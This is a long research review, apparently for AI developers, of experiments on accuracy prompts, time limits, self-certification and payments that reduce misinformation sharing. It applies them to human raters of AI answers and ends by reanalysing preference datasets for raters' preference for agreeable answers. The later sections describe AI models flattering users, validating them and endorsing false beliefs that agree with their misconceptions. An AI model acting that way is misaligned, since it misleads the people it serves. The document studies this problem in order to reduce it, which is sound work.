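Roozenbeek and colleagues suggested several reasons for the smaller effect. They ran their survey later in the pandemic, when people may have become better at recognising false claims about the virus. They had to replace some outdated headlines, with help from the original researchers. They also recruited from a different panel.

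Their main criticism was that the published article did not mention the study's original prediction. Before collecting data, Pennycook and colleagues had registered a prediction that the prompt would make people less willing to share false headlines. Instead, people became more willing to share true ones, and the article reported the gain in discernment. The replication's results were closer to the original prediction. On the six-point scale, willingness to share false headlines fell from 3.04 to 2.89, while willingness to share true ones fell from 3.23 to 3.15, a change small enough to be due to chance.

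Roozenbeek and colleagues also raised doubts about who benefits from the prompt. It had a significant effect on Democrats but not on Republicans, and they detected no effect among people who passed all three attention checks. Both findings are weak, because the differences between Democrats and Republicans and between attentive and inattentive people were not significant.

Pennycook and Rand addressed these doubts in their pooled analysis and counted the replication as a success. With many more participants, they found that attentive people responded more to prompts, the reverse of what Roozenbeek and colleagues had suspected. The effect of prompts did not differ significantly by party on the representative panels, but on MTurk it was weaker for Republicans, though still positive. Pennycook and Rand gave the MTurk result less weight because Republicans there share no more false news than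 Democrats do, whereas on the other panels Republicans share more.

In their review, Pennycook and Rand also argue that independent replications add less when a study is an online survey, because another team would only be launching the same questionnaire. But in the replication, much the same questionnaire produced an effect less than half the size with a different panel a few months later, which is a reason to doubt their argument. A developer should expect at least as much variation between groups of raters.

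The argument turned to politics in 2022, when a group led by Sander van der Linden wrote to the editors of *Psychological Science* that accuracy prompts had "little to no effect" on Republicans. *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing on both sides* (Fleischman, 2024) describes how the two camps responded by agreeing to analyse the same data together, which researchers call an adversarial collaboration. One team was Cameron Martel, Pennycook and Rand, and the other was van der Linden, Jay Van Bavel and Steve Rathje.

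The joint paper *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (2024) covers 21 experiments with 27,828 participants. Its 70 versions of the analysis differed in how they measured people's politics, which participants they excluded and which prompts they counted. Prompts improved sharing discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 versions, but in half of them the improvement was significantly smaller than among Democrats or liberals. Fleischman reports that willingness to share falsehoods fell by 3.3% to 14.6% among Republicans and by 7.6% to 19.1% among Democrats.

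Both teams made concessions. Van der Linden's team co-authored a paper that contradicts the claim of "little to no effect". Pennycook told Fleischman that the analyses van der Linden's team had named in advance as most important mostly confirmed that team's prediction of a weaker effect on Republicans. The teams never agreed on whether the effect is really weaker for Republicans. Pennycook called the question "pretty ambiguous" and said any difference would be hard to detect. Counting how many of the 70 analyses support each side cannot settle it, because they all draw on the same 21 experiments and so are not independent.

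The points of agreement are more relevant to AI feedback than the point in dispute. Partisans have a reason besides accuracy to like a headline, and raters may likewise have one to like an answer that agrees with the user. Accuracy prompts had some effect on people in both parties, so a competing motive does not seem to eliminate their effect.

### Sixteen countries and nine interventions

Nearly all of this work was American until Arechar, Allen and colleagues surveyed 34,286 people for *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* (2023). Each participant saw ten true and ten false headlines about the coronavirus. Some rated the headlines' accuracy, and others said whether they would share them. Two more groups did the sharing task after either an accuracy prompt, which asked them to judge one unrelated headline, or four tips on spotting false news.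 The prompt improved sharing discernment on average, mainly by making people less willing to share false headlines, and it was about twice as effective as the tips. Yet participants in every country rated the tips as more helpful. Developers who asked raters which reminder they found most useful could therefore choose the less effective one.

The prompt had the largest effect in countries where people were much better at judging accuracy than at deciding what to share (r = 0.76 across countries). Arechar and colleagues conclude that prompts are unlikely to help where this gap is small, or against false claims that most people believe.

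Part of that correlation may come from how the gap and the prompt's effect were calculated. Arechar and colleagues calculated the gap by subtracting ordinary sharing discernment from accuracy discernment, and the prompt's effect by subtracting ordinary sharing discernment from prompted sharing discernment. If a country's ordinary sharing discernment came out too low by chance, both the gap and the effect would look too large. The same problem affects Pennycook and Rand's finding that prompts worked best in experiments where the control group had the lowest discernment. But Arechar and colleagues also found that the less accurate a headline seemed to people rating accuracy, the more the prompt reduced sharing of it (r = 0.91). This evidence is cleaner because neither figure was calculated from the other.

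Averaging several people's ratings is an alternative to making each person more careful. In the same study, the average of about 15 people's accuracy ratings was enough to tell a true headline from a false one more than 90% of the time in almost every country. But these people were rating accuracy, and averaging 15 people's preferences may not work as well.

Accuracy prompts are one of several ways to reduce the sharing of false news. *Combating misinformation*, a "megastudy" of 33,233 Americans, tested nine interventions in an identical setting, using false, misleading and true headlines about health and politics. A wide variety of the interventions helped people tell true headlines from false or misleading ones, both when judging accuracy and when deciding what to share. Researchers in this field have tried accuracy prompts, literacy tips, debunking and "inoculation", which teaches people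 about manipulative techniques before they encounter them. If interventions with different psychological mechanisms can all help, inattention is unlikely to be the only cause of careless sharing, and a developer need not rely on reminders alone.

A consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), gives more weight to motives. It lists nudges, the category that includes accuracy prompts, as one of four approaches aimed at individuals, alongside debunking, "prebunking" (warning people in advance) and teaching digital literacy. It also cites an analysis in which partisan motives explained the sharing of misinformation better than any other single model, and notes that people sometimes share stories they know to be false because they expect social rewards.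 Three of the statement's seven authors, van der Linden, Roozenbeek and Van Bavel, had been on the sceptical side of the dispute over prompts, so it isn't a neutral verdict. It does show that psychologists have not settled on the inattention account.

*Good news or bad news* (Wang, Jin and Li, 2025), a small Chinese study, asked 53 high school students how willing they were to share true and false headlines, some cheerful and some grim. The students were about equally poor at separating true from false for both kinds of headline, but their response bias differed. They leaned towards sharing cheerful headlines (c = −0.36) and against sharing grim ones (c = 0.42), whether or not the headlines were true. A pleasant, agreeable tone could have a similar effect on people rating AI answers.

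Wang and colleagues then designed a prompt to address this weakness, encouraging another 40 students to consider the accuracy of cheerful headlines in particular. Each student rated ten headlines without the prompt and ten with it, and the prompt reduced their willingness to share false ones. The evidence is weak because there were few students and all of them received the prompt. The fall in sharing false headlines could also mean either that the students had become more discerning or that they had only become less fond of good news. Someone testing a prompt that warns raters about flattery would face the same ambiguity unless the test included friendly answers that were correct.

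### Trials on Twitter and Facebook

In the surveys, people only said what they would share. Pennycook and colleagues also tested a prompt on the real behaviour of more than 5,000 Twitter users who had shared articles from Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers rate as untrustworthy. The researchers followed these users from automated accounts with harmless names such as CookingBot, and sent those who followed back a private message asking them to judge the accuracy of a neutral headline. They randomised the date each user received the message, so on any given day they could compare users who had just received it with users who were still waiting.

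Few people replied to the message, but the news that users shared over the next 24 hours came from more trustworthy sources. Users did not know they were in an experiment, so they can't have been trying to please the researchers, which is a common worry about surveys. But the trial could not detect longer-lasting effects, and it measured the reputation of the source, which is only a rough guide to whether a particular story is true.

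*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports two later and much larger trials, one on Facebook with 33,043,471 American users and another on Twitter with 75,763 users.

The Facebook trial ran for three weeks in early 2023. Researchers at Meta, Facebook's owner, replaced an average of about three ordinary advertisements per user with accuracy prompts. One group saw tips for thinking critically before sharing, a second saw a nine-second video urging them to "check for accuracy", and a third saw the tips, a poll question about how important accuracy is, or a message that 88% of Americans think it is important that the news they read is accurate. Meta then counted posts that fact-checkers, a panel of users or its own software had flagged as misinformation.

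In the hour after the first prompt, users were 1.8% less likely to share any misinformation than users who had seen an ordinary advertisement. All of the detectable effect came from the 6.5% of users who had shared misinformation in the previous week, among whom the reduction was 2.6%. The prompts did not significantly reduce other posts. Over the full three weeks, the researchers detected no effect on misinformation, even among the recent sharers.

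On Twitter, the academic researchers repeated the reminder far more often. In three experiments lasting 8 to 22 days, they bought advertisements aimed at active users who had recently shared links to low-quality news sites, posts about a "deep state" or hashtags from a Canadian protest against vaccination rules. Users saw about three prompts a day, drawn from 50 different videos to keep them from learning to ignore the messages. The prompted group shared 3.7% less low-quality content than the control group. Only about 60% of the prompted group saw an advertisement, and the estimated reduction for those who did was 6.3%.

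The prompts had no significant effect on how much other content people shared or on the fraction of everything they shared that was low-quality. The trial is therefore better evidence that users shared less low-quality content than that they became more discerning.

Prompts had no significant effect in a fourth Twitter experiment, with 81,290 users who had not recently shared low-quality news. Lin and Pennycook recommend aiming prompts at people who are likely to share misinformation, since the others have nothing to improve. Including raters with nothing to improve would likewise dilute a prompt's average effect. If a prompt helped only careless raters, and they supplied a tenth of the ratings, the average improvement across all ratings would be a tenth of the improvement in theirs.

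### Survey effects and field effects compared

The field effects were smaller than the survey effects:

| Setting | What the researchers measured | Change with prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 American surveys | Willingness to share false headlines | −10% |
| Survey in 16 countries | Willingness to share false headlines | −9.4% |
| Facebook, first hour | Chance that a recent sharer posted any misinformation | −2.6% |
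| Facebook, three weeks | The same | None detected |
| Twitter, 8 to 22 days | Low-quality content from recent sharers | −3.7% |
| Twitter, users who saw a prompt | The same (estimate) | −6.3% |

These percentages don't measure quite the same thing. A survey participant can move from "likely" to "slightly likely" to share, while a Facebook user either posts a story or doesn't. Lin and Pennycook give other reasons to expect a difference. Everyone in a survey receives the prompt, whereas people scroll past advertisements. Survey researchers know which headlines are false, while field researchers rely on software and ratings of news sites, whose errors blur any real effect. Prompted users may also have affected the control group, since people can't pass on a story from someone who didn't share it. On the other hand, survey participants may overestimate how careful they would be when sharing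 outside the survey.

A rating task is more like the survey in most of these respects. The developer controls the screen, so every rater will at least be shown the prompt, and raters' choices don't depend on what other people post. The survey figures may therefore be the better guide to the effect of a single reminder, while the field trials are more useful for judging the effect of repeated reminders.

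### How long a prompt lasts

The surveys are too short to show much about how long the prompt's effect lasts. In eight of the experiments that Pennycook and Rand pooled, researchers recorded the order in which people saw the 20 to 30 headlines. The prompt raised discernment by 0.065 over the first four headlines and by 0.045 over the rest. The evidence for a decline was borderline (p = 0.062), and the effect appeared steady after the first few headlines. Roozenbeek and colleagues also found borderline evidence of a decline over their 30 headlines (p = 0.052), and some sign that the prompt had most of its effect on the first few.

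The effect seems to weaken early and then hold for at least a few minutes. The Facebook result suggests that it does not last for weeks after a handful of reminders, and Lin and Pennycook think that each prompt probably wears off soon after the browsing session in which it appears. On Twitter, where prompts arrived every day in varied forms, the effect did not shrink during the campaign. The frequency of the prompts is the most obvious explanation for this difference, but the trials do not prove it because they also differed in platform, audience and measure of misinformation. If frequency does explain it, that would be a reason not to rely on a single reminder shown to raters on the day they are hired.

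### From sharing news to rating for a living

The study closest to a paid rating job concerns content moderators, who review posts for technology companies. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) worked with TaskUs, a company that supplies moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines. The illusory truth effect is the tendency to find a claim more believable after seeing it before. Moderators see many false claims, so the researchers wanted to know whether the job was making them more credulous.

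In the first experiment, 199 moderators rated how interesting 16 headlines were, filled in some questionnaires, and then judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They called 48.5% of the repeated headlines true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones, so reviewing content for a living evidently did not make them immune to the effect of repetition. The increase was about the same for true and false headlines.

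A second experiment, with 239 other moderators, changed only the opening task. Some again rated how interesting the headlines were, while others rated their accuracy. Rating accuracy from the start removed the extra belief in repeated false headlines. Lin and colleagues recommend that companies occasionally ask moderators to judge accuracy, even when that isn't their main task.

This shows that a question about accuracy can affect professionals during a working day. Unlike the prompts in the sharing studies, though, this intervention had moderators judge the accuracy of every headline they would later see again, so they may partly have remembered their first verdicts. The experiment tested whether moderators resisted the effect of repetition, not whether they judged unfamiliar claims any better. A general warning may not give the same protection. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the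 evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) pools many experiments and reports that telling people that some statements might be false made no significant difference to the effect. Asking raters to judge the accuracy of each answer may therefore help even if a notice at the top of the screen does not.

People in the sharing studies who become warier of news can share less of it, but a paid rater who must choose between two answers can't reject both. Greater wariness of both answers won't alter the choice unless it changes how they compare. For a developer, the gain in sharing discernment is therefore more informative than the 10% fall in willingness to share false headlines. But the discernment gain comes from ratings of separate headlines, so it doesn't translate directly into a number of corrected choices.

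Raters also read whole answers, which may contain one false sentence among several true ones. A headline usually makes a single claim, so a reader who remembers to think about accuracy knows what to check.

None of these studies followed people through hundreds of consecutive judgments, but the standard survey could be adapted to do so fairly easily. A developer could randomly assign raters to see no prompt, one prompt at the start, or a prompt after every 25 comparisons, worded differently each time. The developer would mix in pairs with a known right answer, some where the user is correct and some where the user is mistaken. Comparing the groups on the tenth, hundredth and four-hundredth pairs would show how quickly a prompt's effect fades, and whether repeating the prompt restores the effect or raters just learn to click past it.

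## Experiments that add time, steps or stakes when people judge news

People can easily ignore an accuracy prompt, but researchers have also tested measures that are harder to ignore. They have limited the time people have to judge a headline, required an extra step before sharing, and paid or fined people according to whether the news they shared was true.

### Judging news in a hurry

Bago and colleagues tested whether thinking helps people recognize false news or helps them defend the news they like. Some psychologists argue that people use deliberation to protect their political identity, in which case more thinking should drive Democrats and Republicans further apart. The researchers had 1,012 MTurk workers judge 16 political headlines, half of them true. About 600 gave a quick answer during a memory task and then a second, unhurried answer. The rest judged each headline once, at their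 own pace.

On the second look, people believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. Thinking made them neither more nor less partisan. They corrected themselves just as much when a headline suited their party as when it didn't, and they favoured headlines that suited their party as much after thinking as before. Users who rate replies to their own opinions are in much the same position as partisans reading friendly news. Extra thought might help them notice a falsehood without weakening their general preference for replies that agree with them.

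In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) dropped the memory task to test time pressure alone. They showed 32 headlines to 760 Americans and gave about half of the participants six seconds to judge each one. The hurried group got 69.6% right and the unhurried group 72.7%. Discrimination ability was also lower in the hurried group (1.17 against 1.44), but response bias was almost the same, with both groups leaning towards calling news false. The hurried group did worse even though everyone earned five pence for each correct answer.

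Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, ran a two-week experiment on 110 participants' own phones. Three times a day, participants received a notification with a headline that a major outlet had just published. Some saw the original, some a paraphrase by GPT-4, and some a version into which GPT-4 had inserted false information. For randomly selected items, participants had only seven seconds to read, but they always had unlimited time to judge. The reading limit raised belief in false items by 0.22 on a five-point scale and did not significantly change belief in true ones. The gap in belief between true and false items narrowed by about a quarter. Willingness to share did not change significantly, though participants wanted to share only 11% of true items and 7% of false ones, which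 left little room for a difference.

Limiting reading time is similar to having a rater skim. An AI answer of several hundred words takes more than a minute to read, and on this evidence, thinking about it afterwards won't fully make up for reading it too fast.

The three studies disagree about true news. In Sultan and colleagues' experiment, hurried people made more mistakes on both true and false headlines. In the other two, hurry increased belief only in false news, which means it made people both less discriminating and more inclined to say "true". But people with more time did not reject more true news in any of the three studies. That is reassuring for developers who worry that slower raters would mark down correct answers that agree with the user.

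### Extra time for people who already have enough

All three experiments measured the harm of taking time away. In Sultan and colleagues' pilot study, people with no limit took a median of 6.9 seconds per headline, so a six-second limit gave most of them less time than they would have used. The three-percentage-point difference therefore suggests how much a developer could regain by removing a deadline that rushes raters. It doesn't indicate how much a delay would help raters who already take their time.

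Bago and colleagues compared people who judged headlines twice, first in a rush and then with more time, with people who judged them once at their own pace. In a pre-test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines, the second look recovered most of the accuracy lost by rushing, but the final answers were still worse at telling true headlines from false ones than those of people who answered only once. With political headlines, the two groups did about equally well overall. A second look therefore gave no advantage over a single unhurried one in either comparison, perhaps because people stuck to their snap answers. This fits the small and uncertain gain that Lawson and colleagues found from telling people to reflect. It is also a reason not to ask raters for a snap choice first, except in experiments on snap choices.

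### Explaining before sharing

Requiring an explanation gives people something to do with the extra time. When Fazio asked people for one, they were less willing than a control group to share false headlines, but about as willing to share true ones (2.20 against 2.17 on the six-point scale). The difference in willingness to share true and false headlines was d = 0.56 in the explaining group and d = 0.09 in the control group.

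The effect was weaker for headlines that participants had already seen once in the experiment. Explaining lowered willingness to share false headlines by 0.42 points when they were new and by 0.22 when they were familiar. Fazio suggests that repetition had made the familiar ones seem truer. This could also be a problem when people rate AI answers, because a sycophantic answer often repeats what the user has just said. If a user says the sun is yellow and the assistant agrees, raters have already read the claim once when they reach it in the answer.

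Jahanbakhsh, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation*, got a less favourable result for true news. They split 1,668 MTurk workers into groups with increasingly demanding tasks. Asking people whether each headline was accurate reduced sharing of false headlines by 37% and of true ones by 18%. Also asking them to write a reason cut the remaining sharing by a further 27% for false headlines and 14% for true ones. Together, the two steps reduced sharing of false headlines by just over half and of true ones by nearly 30%. When people also had to work through a checklist of possible reasons, they shared fewer headlines of both kinds, but the ratio of true to false headlines shared did not improve further.

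The researchers count the first two steps as successes because false headlines made up a smaller part of what people shared. In their example, someone who shares 20% of true posts and 10% of false ones cuts back to 15% and 5%. The gap between the two rates is still ten percentage points, but the person now shares three true posts for every false one instead of two. That would be useful on a social network, but the gap is a better guide for raters who have to pick one of two answers. Neither step changed the gap significantly (p = 0.07 for the accuracy question and p = 0.80 for the written reason).

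It isn't clear why true headlines suffered here and not in Fazio's experiment, but the choice of headlines may be part of the explanation. Fazio's were all political, whereas Jahanbakhsh and colleagues included some surprising facts, such as that there are more trees on Earth than stars in the Milky Way, which only a quarter of participants believed. Someone who believes such a fact may be unable to say why and lose confidence in it. A rater who vaguely remembers that the sun is white could react the same way when asked for reasons.

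### Certifying that a post is true

Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2024), in *Self-certification*, combined the accuracy question with a rule that people could share only posts they had marked as true, though they were free to lie. The 149 participants were playing a game in which they tried to gain followers, and each post they shared gained them about a hundred, whether or not it was true.

The rule raised sharing discernment by 0.17 compared with no intervention. Asking people to judge every post without the rule raised it by 0.05, which was not significant. The published figures imply that the rule reduced sharing of false posts by about 23 percentage points, but also reduced sharing of true posts by 6 or 7. People marked about as many posts as true with the rule as without it, so there was no sign that they had become better judges or started lying. The rule worked by stopping them from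 sharing posts they already disbelieved.

In a second experiment, Howe and colleagues chose posts about American politics that people were especially keen to share, and correctly labeled each post as true or false for some of the 400 participants.

| Measure | Rise in sharing discernment |
|---|---|
| Self-certification alone | 0.07 |
| Fact-check labels alone | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Both | 0.29 |

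Without labels, people believed almost 40% of the false posts, so the rule could not stop them from sharing those. Labels halved that figure, but people still shared posts they knew were false. If a developer's raters both miss errors and prefer agreeable answers, fixing only one of these problems may therefore help little. The game exaggerated the second problem, though, because it rewarded people for sharing falsehoods.

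A third experiment, with 434 people, compared three interventions. A single-headline accuracy prompt had no effect on discernment (−0.01). Short training in how to use a post's source, tone and evidence raised it by 0.22. Self-certification raised it by 0.23 when combined with a warning on posts that most earlier participants had thought false. The comparison unfairly favored the training, because every false post came from a source the training had named as unreliable.

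*I Think This News Is Accurate* (Capraro and Celadin, 2023) tested a similar measure, in which people used the words of the title to endorse a headline. People became less willing to share fake news and more willing to share real news, so overall sharing stayed the same. This is the most encouraging pattern for AI feedback, where the number of choices is fixed.

### Friction on Twitter

In 2020 Twitter began asking people whether they wanted to read an article before retweeting it. According to TechRadar's *Twitter prompt for making people read articles before re-tweeting is effective*, the company reported after three months that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and that the number of people opening articles before retweeting had risen by 33%. Some people then decided not to retweet. The figures are evidence that people read more, but they don't show whether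 people judged articles better, because Twitter did not separate true articles from false ones.

That October, shortly before the presidential election, Twitter changed its retweet button to invite people to add a comment. Ershov and Morales (2024), in *Sharing News Left and Right*, examined more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets and found that the change reduced the sharing of news, more for left-wing outlets than for right-wing ones. Twitter introduced the new button for everyone at once, which makes its effect harder to separate from that of the election. Still, the result suggests that the same small obstacle can discourage some people more than others. If a pause led conscientious raters to skip difficult comparisons while careless ones clicked through, the data could get worse.

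The strongest evidence from a platform concerns rudeness. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week randomised trial with 219,052 Twitter users. When someone in the prompted group was about to send a reply that Twitter's software classed as offensive, a message offered the chance to edit or delete it. People cancelled 9% of these replies, revised 22% and sent the other 69% unchanged. The prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group, with no significant change in its total number of replies.

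Twitter's software was good at finding offensive replies (human annotators agreed with 95% of its selections), so Twitter could avoid interrupting people who wrote inoffensive ones. A developer could similarly interrupt raters only on pairs where a mistake seems likely, such as when one answer agrees with the user and the other doesn't. But it is easier to see that a tweet is rude, once someone points it out, than to see that a claim about light scattering is false.

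Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) compared several measures in a randomised experiment on Twitter during the 2022 midterm elections. These included an extra click to confirm sharing, a request to consider the content carefully, fact-checking, and a message that made people aware of misinformation. The awareness message worked best, reducing the sharing of false news and increasing the sharing of true news. In the researchers' model of the results, all the measures worked partly by making people think about their reputation. Anonymous raters have little reputation to protect, so these measures might affect them less.

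### Payment and penalties

*Truth warrants* (Nichols, 2025) reviews experiments in which paying people for accuracy made them better at telling true news from false and more selective about what they shared. But people who could earn bonuses for likes and comments shared more conspiracy theories, and people given an incentive to identify news that their own political side would like became worse at judging accuracy. The effect of any bonus for raters of AI answers would likewise depend on what it rewarded.

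It is surprising that payment worked here, because Enke and colleagues found that offering people a month's salary barely improved their answers to reasoning problems. Payment may help more with news because people can already recognise much false news and need only a reason to try, whereas trying harder does not teach them a rule of probability they don't know.

Nichols also proposes letting people who post on a social network stake their own money on the truth of a post. Anyone could challenge the post, and would receive the stake if it proved false. The experiments used a simpler version of this "truth warrant". People gained ten cents for each true headline they chose to vouch for and lost ten cents for each false one. Another group could vouch for headlines with no money at stake.

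Participants also gained five cents for sharing a headline that earlier readers had found interesting and lost five cents for sharing a boring one, whether or not the headline was true. These payments were meant to imitate social media. The first experiment had 1,490 participants, and the third had 1,784 and included a group with no payments.

| Comparison | True headlines shared (percentage points) | False headlines shared (percentage points) |
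|---|---|---|
| Free warrants vs rewards for interest only (first experiment) | +10.5 | No detectable change |
| Paid warrants vs rewards for interest only (first experiment) | +24.3 | −8.2 |
| Paid warrants vs rewards for interest only (third experiment) | +23.1 | −11.7 |
| Rewards for interest only vs no payments (third experiment) | +4.3 | +27.4 |
| Paid warrants vs no payments (third experiment) | +27.4 | +15.7 |

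Paid warrants look very effective compared with a system that rewards people for being interesting. Compared with no payments, they still improved discernment by 0.12, but people shared more of both true and false headlines. The warrants undid less than half of the increase in false sharing caused by the reward for being interesting. A developer might do better to remove an incentive that favours agreeable answers than to add a second incentive against them.

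The design also makes it hard to tell how much the penalty contributed. Paid warrants combined a fine for false headlines with a ten-cent reward for true ones, so the reward may explain some of the rise in true sharing.

Nichols found some sign that the warrants affected choices that carried no penalty. Each participant in the first experiment saw five false but interesting headlines and could earn five cents by sharing any of them without a warrant. People with free warrants shared an average of 1.95 of the five without a warrant, and people with paid warrants shared 1.40. People with paid warrants may have mistakenly vouched for some of the others, but they also shared fewer false headlines in total.

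Other people's warrants were a less useful guide to the truth. In a second experiment, 2,003 readers rated the accuracy of headlines from 1 to 7. Learning that someone had staked money on a headline raised its rating by 0.36 if it was true and by 0.29 if it was false. The warrants made readers more trusting but hardly better at telling true headlines from false ones. If developers ask raters to certify their choices, they should probably not show those certifications to the next rater.

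### Ability, attention and motive

Of these measures, only extra time clearly changed how well people judged news without labels or training, and it only let them use what they already knew. Asking for an explanation seems to work mainly by affecting attention. Self-certification adds a step, but it works by affecting people's motives, because anyone who disbelieves a post must either decide not to share it or lie.

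Money also works mainly by changing people's motives. In Nichols's first experiment, people with paid warrants spent about a third of a second longer on true headlines than people with free warrants. The extra time accounted for only about 0.01 of the 0.23 difference in discernment between the two groups. But response time is a crude measure of attention, because people can attend to different things without taking longer.

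There is much less evidence on how long the effects last. The time limits affected people's judgments of the current headline, but the researchers did not test whether rushing one judgment made the next one worse. Fazio and Jahanbakhsh et al. asked for a judgment or explanation with every headline, so their results don't show whether the habit would last after the requests stopped.

Prompts to reconsider can become less effective with repetition. In Katsaros and colleagues' trial, people were most likely to revise or cancel a reply the first time they saw the message, and more likely to send it unchanged each time after that. This happened even though Twitter showed each person the message at most twice a day. A rater might see a similar message hundreds of times in a shift. But the prompted group also wrote about 6% fewer offensive replies in the first place over the six weeks, so the message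 seems to have had some effect beyond the replies it interrupted.

Paying people for accuracy may have a longer-lasting effect. Nichols cites work by Ceylan and colleagues in which people remained more discerning after the rewards for accuracy stopped. If raters responded the same way, a developer could pay for accuracy during the first few hundred comparisons and then check whether the improvement lasted without the bonus.

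## What existing preference datasets show about rater error and agreement

The news experiments used headlines that researchers had already sorted into true and false. Preference data rarely includes such labels, and most records contain only the rater's pick, not the reason for it. Still, several large collections are public, and researchers have reanalysed them to work out what raters were rewarding. Because nobody slowed these raters down or reminded them about accuracy, the collections can show how often and when raters favour agreement, but not whether a prompt would change that.

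### What matching the user's views added

In 2023 Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowd-workers chose between an assistant's answers for Anthropic. They used only the part meant to make the assistant more helpful. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own views. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the worker's choice from those features:

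P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. Each α is the weight that workers seem to have given that feature when the other features were equal.

The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not been fitted to. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72%, so 23 rough labels predicted choices almost as well as a large neural network. Even the strongest feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by only about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the most predictive features. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

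Users are often right, though, and this analysis did not separate cases where they were right from cases where they were wrong. GPT-4 also supplied the truthfulness labels. Where it did not label a true answer as true, some of the effect attributed to agreement with the user may have come from the answer being correct.

The crowd-worker experiment with the 266 misconceptions avoids this problem, because the user is wrong every time. The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true, and collected five workers' choices for each pair of answers. Workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. At the hardest level, the average worker picked the false answer in more than 35% of cases. Majority votes were more accurate than individual workers' choices.

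The test was severe because each false answer was the one a reward model rated most appealing out of 4,096 drafts, and workers could not look anything up. But workers chose false answers more often with hard misconceptions than with easy ones. If they had done so only because they liked agreement, the rates should have been about the same. At least some workers evidently couldn't tell which answer was right, and prompting them to be accurate would not have given them that knowledge.

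### Reassurance in advice

Many requests to assistants are for advice, which may contain no false statement to catch. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines "social sycophancy" as excessive protection of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. An assistant can protect face by validating the user's feelings, hedging instead of giving clear guidance, or accepting a doubtful assumption in the question.

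The researchers had GPT-4o look for these behaviours in preferred and rejected answers to 1,445 requests for advice from the LMSys, UltraFeedback and PRISM datasets, and in 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF.

| Behaviour | Advice: preferred | Advice: rejected | HH-RLHF: preferred | HH-RLHF: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Is indirect | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
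| Accepts the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness were statistically significant but small. For comparison, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models validated people asking for advice 72% of the time, while human respondents did so 22% of the time. A five-point preference among raters could explain a gap that large only if training greatly enlarged that preference or other causes contributed.

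The labels also don't record whether the validation was warranted. Someone recently bereaved, for example, may need sympathy more than a plan. UltraFeedback's ratings came from GPT-4, so part of the advice result doesn't reflect human raters' judgments.

On framing, raters showed no preference between answers that accepted the user's assumptions and answers that challenged them. Their choices would therefore not help a developer who wants assistants to question doubtful premises.

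### Agreement that the user deserved

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to separate deserved from undeserved agreement with users. They used an AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash, to identify the claims each user made and give each claim a label such as valid, invalid, unsupported or contested. The grader also rated each answer's agreeability on a seven-point scale, from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation).

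They applied it to three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowd-workers picked the more helpful answer as if they had made the request themselves. Chatbot Arena is a website where users put questions to two AI models and vote for the answer they prefer. In Community Alignment, which its creators designed to capture differences in values, people in five countries chose among four answers. The researchers split each of these four-way choices into pairs. After dropping conversations in which the user made no claim, they had 41,783 graded instances.

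| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gap is the first percentage minus the third. It depends partly on how many pairs were tied, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Excluding ties, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

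The gap also varied with what the user had claimed:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The crowd-workers behind HH-RLHF favoured agreeable answers much less when a user made an invalid moral claim than when a user was right about a fact. Some of their overall preference for agreeable answers is therefore a preference for agreeing with users who are right. Sycophancy is commonly explained by human feedback teaching models to flatter because people like being agreed with, but this doesn't fully account for the crowd-workers' preferences.

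Chatbot Arena is the exception, with a gap of 23.4 points on invalid moral claims. Its users vote on answers to their own questions, so someone who wants support in a quarrel can vote for the model that gives it. The user's attitude also seems to matter. When users had made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, the preferred answer in Chatbot Arena tended to be slightly less agreeable than the other one (−3.5 points). Higher stakes had no consistent effect. As the user's claim became more consequential, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

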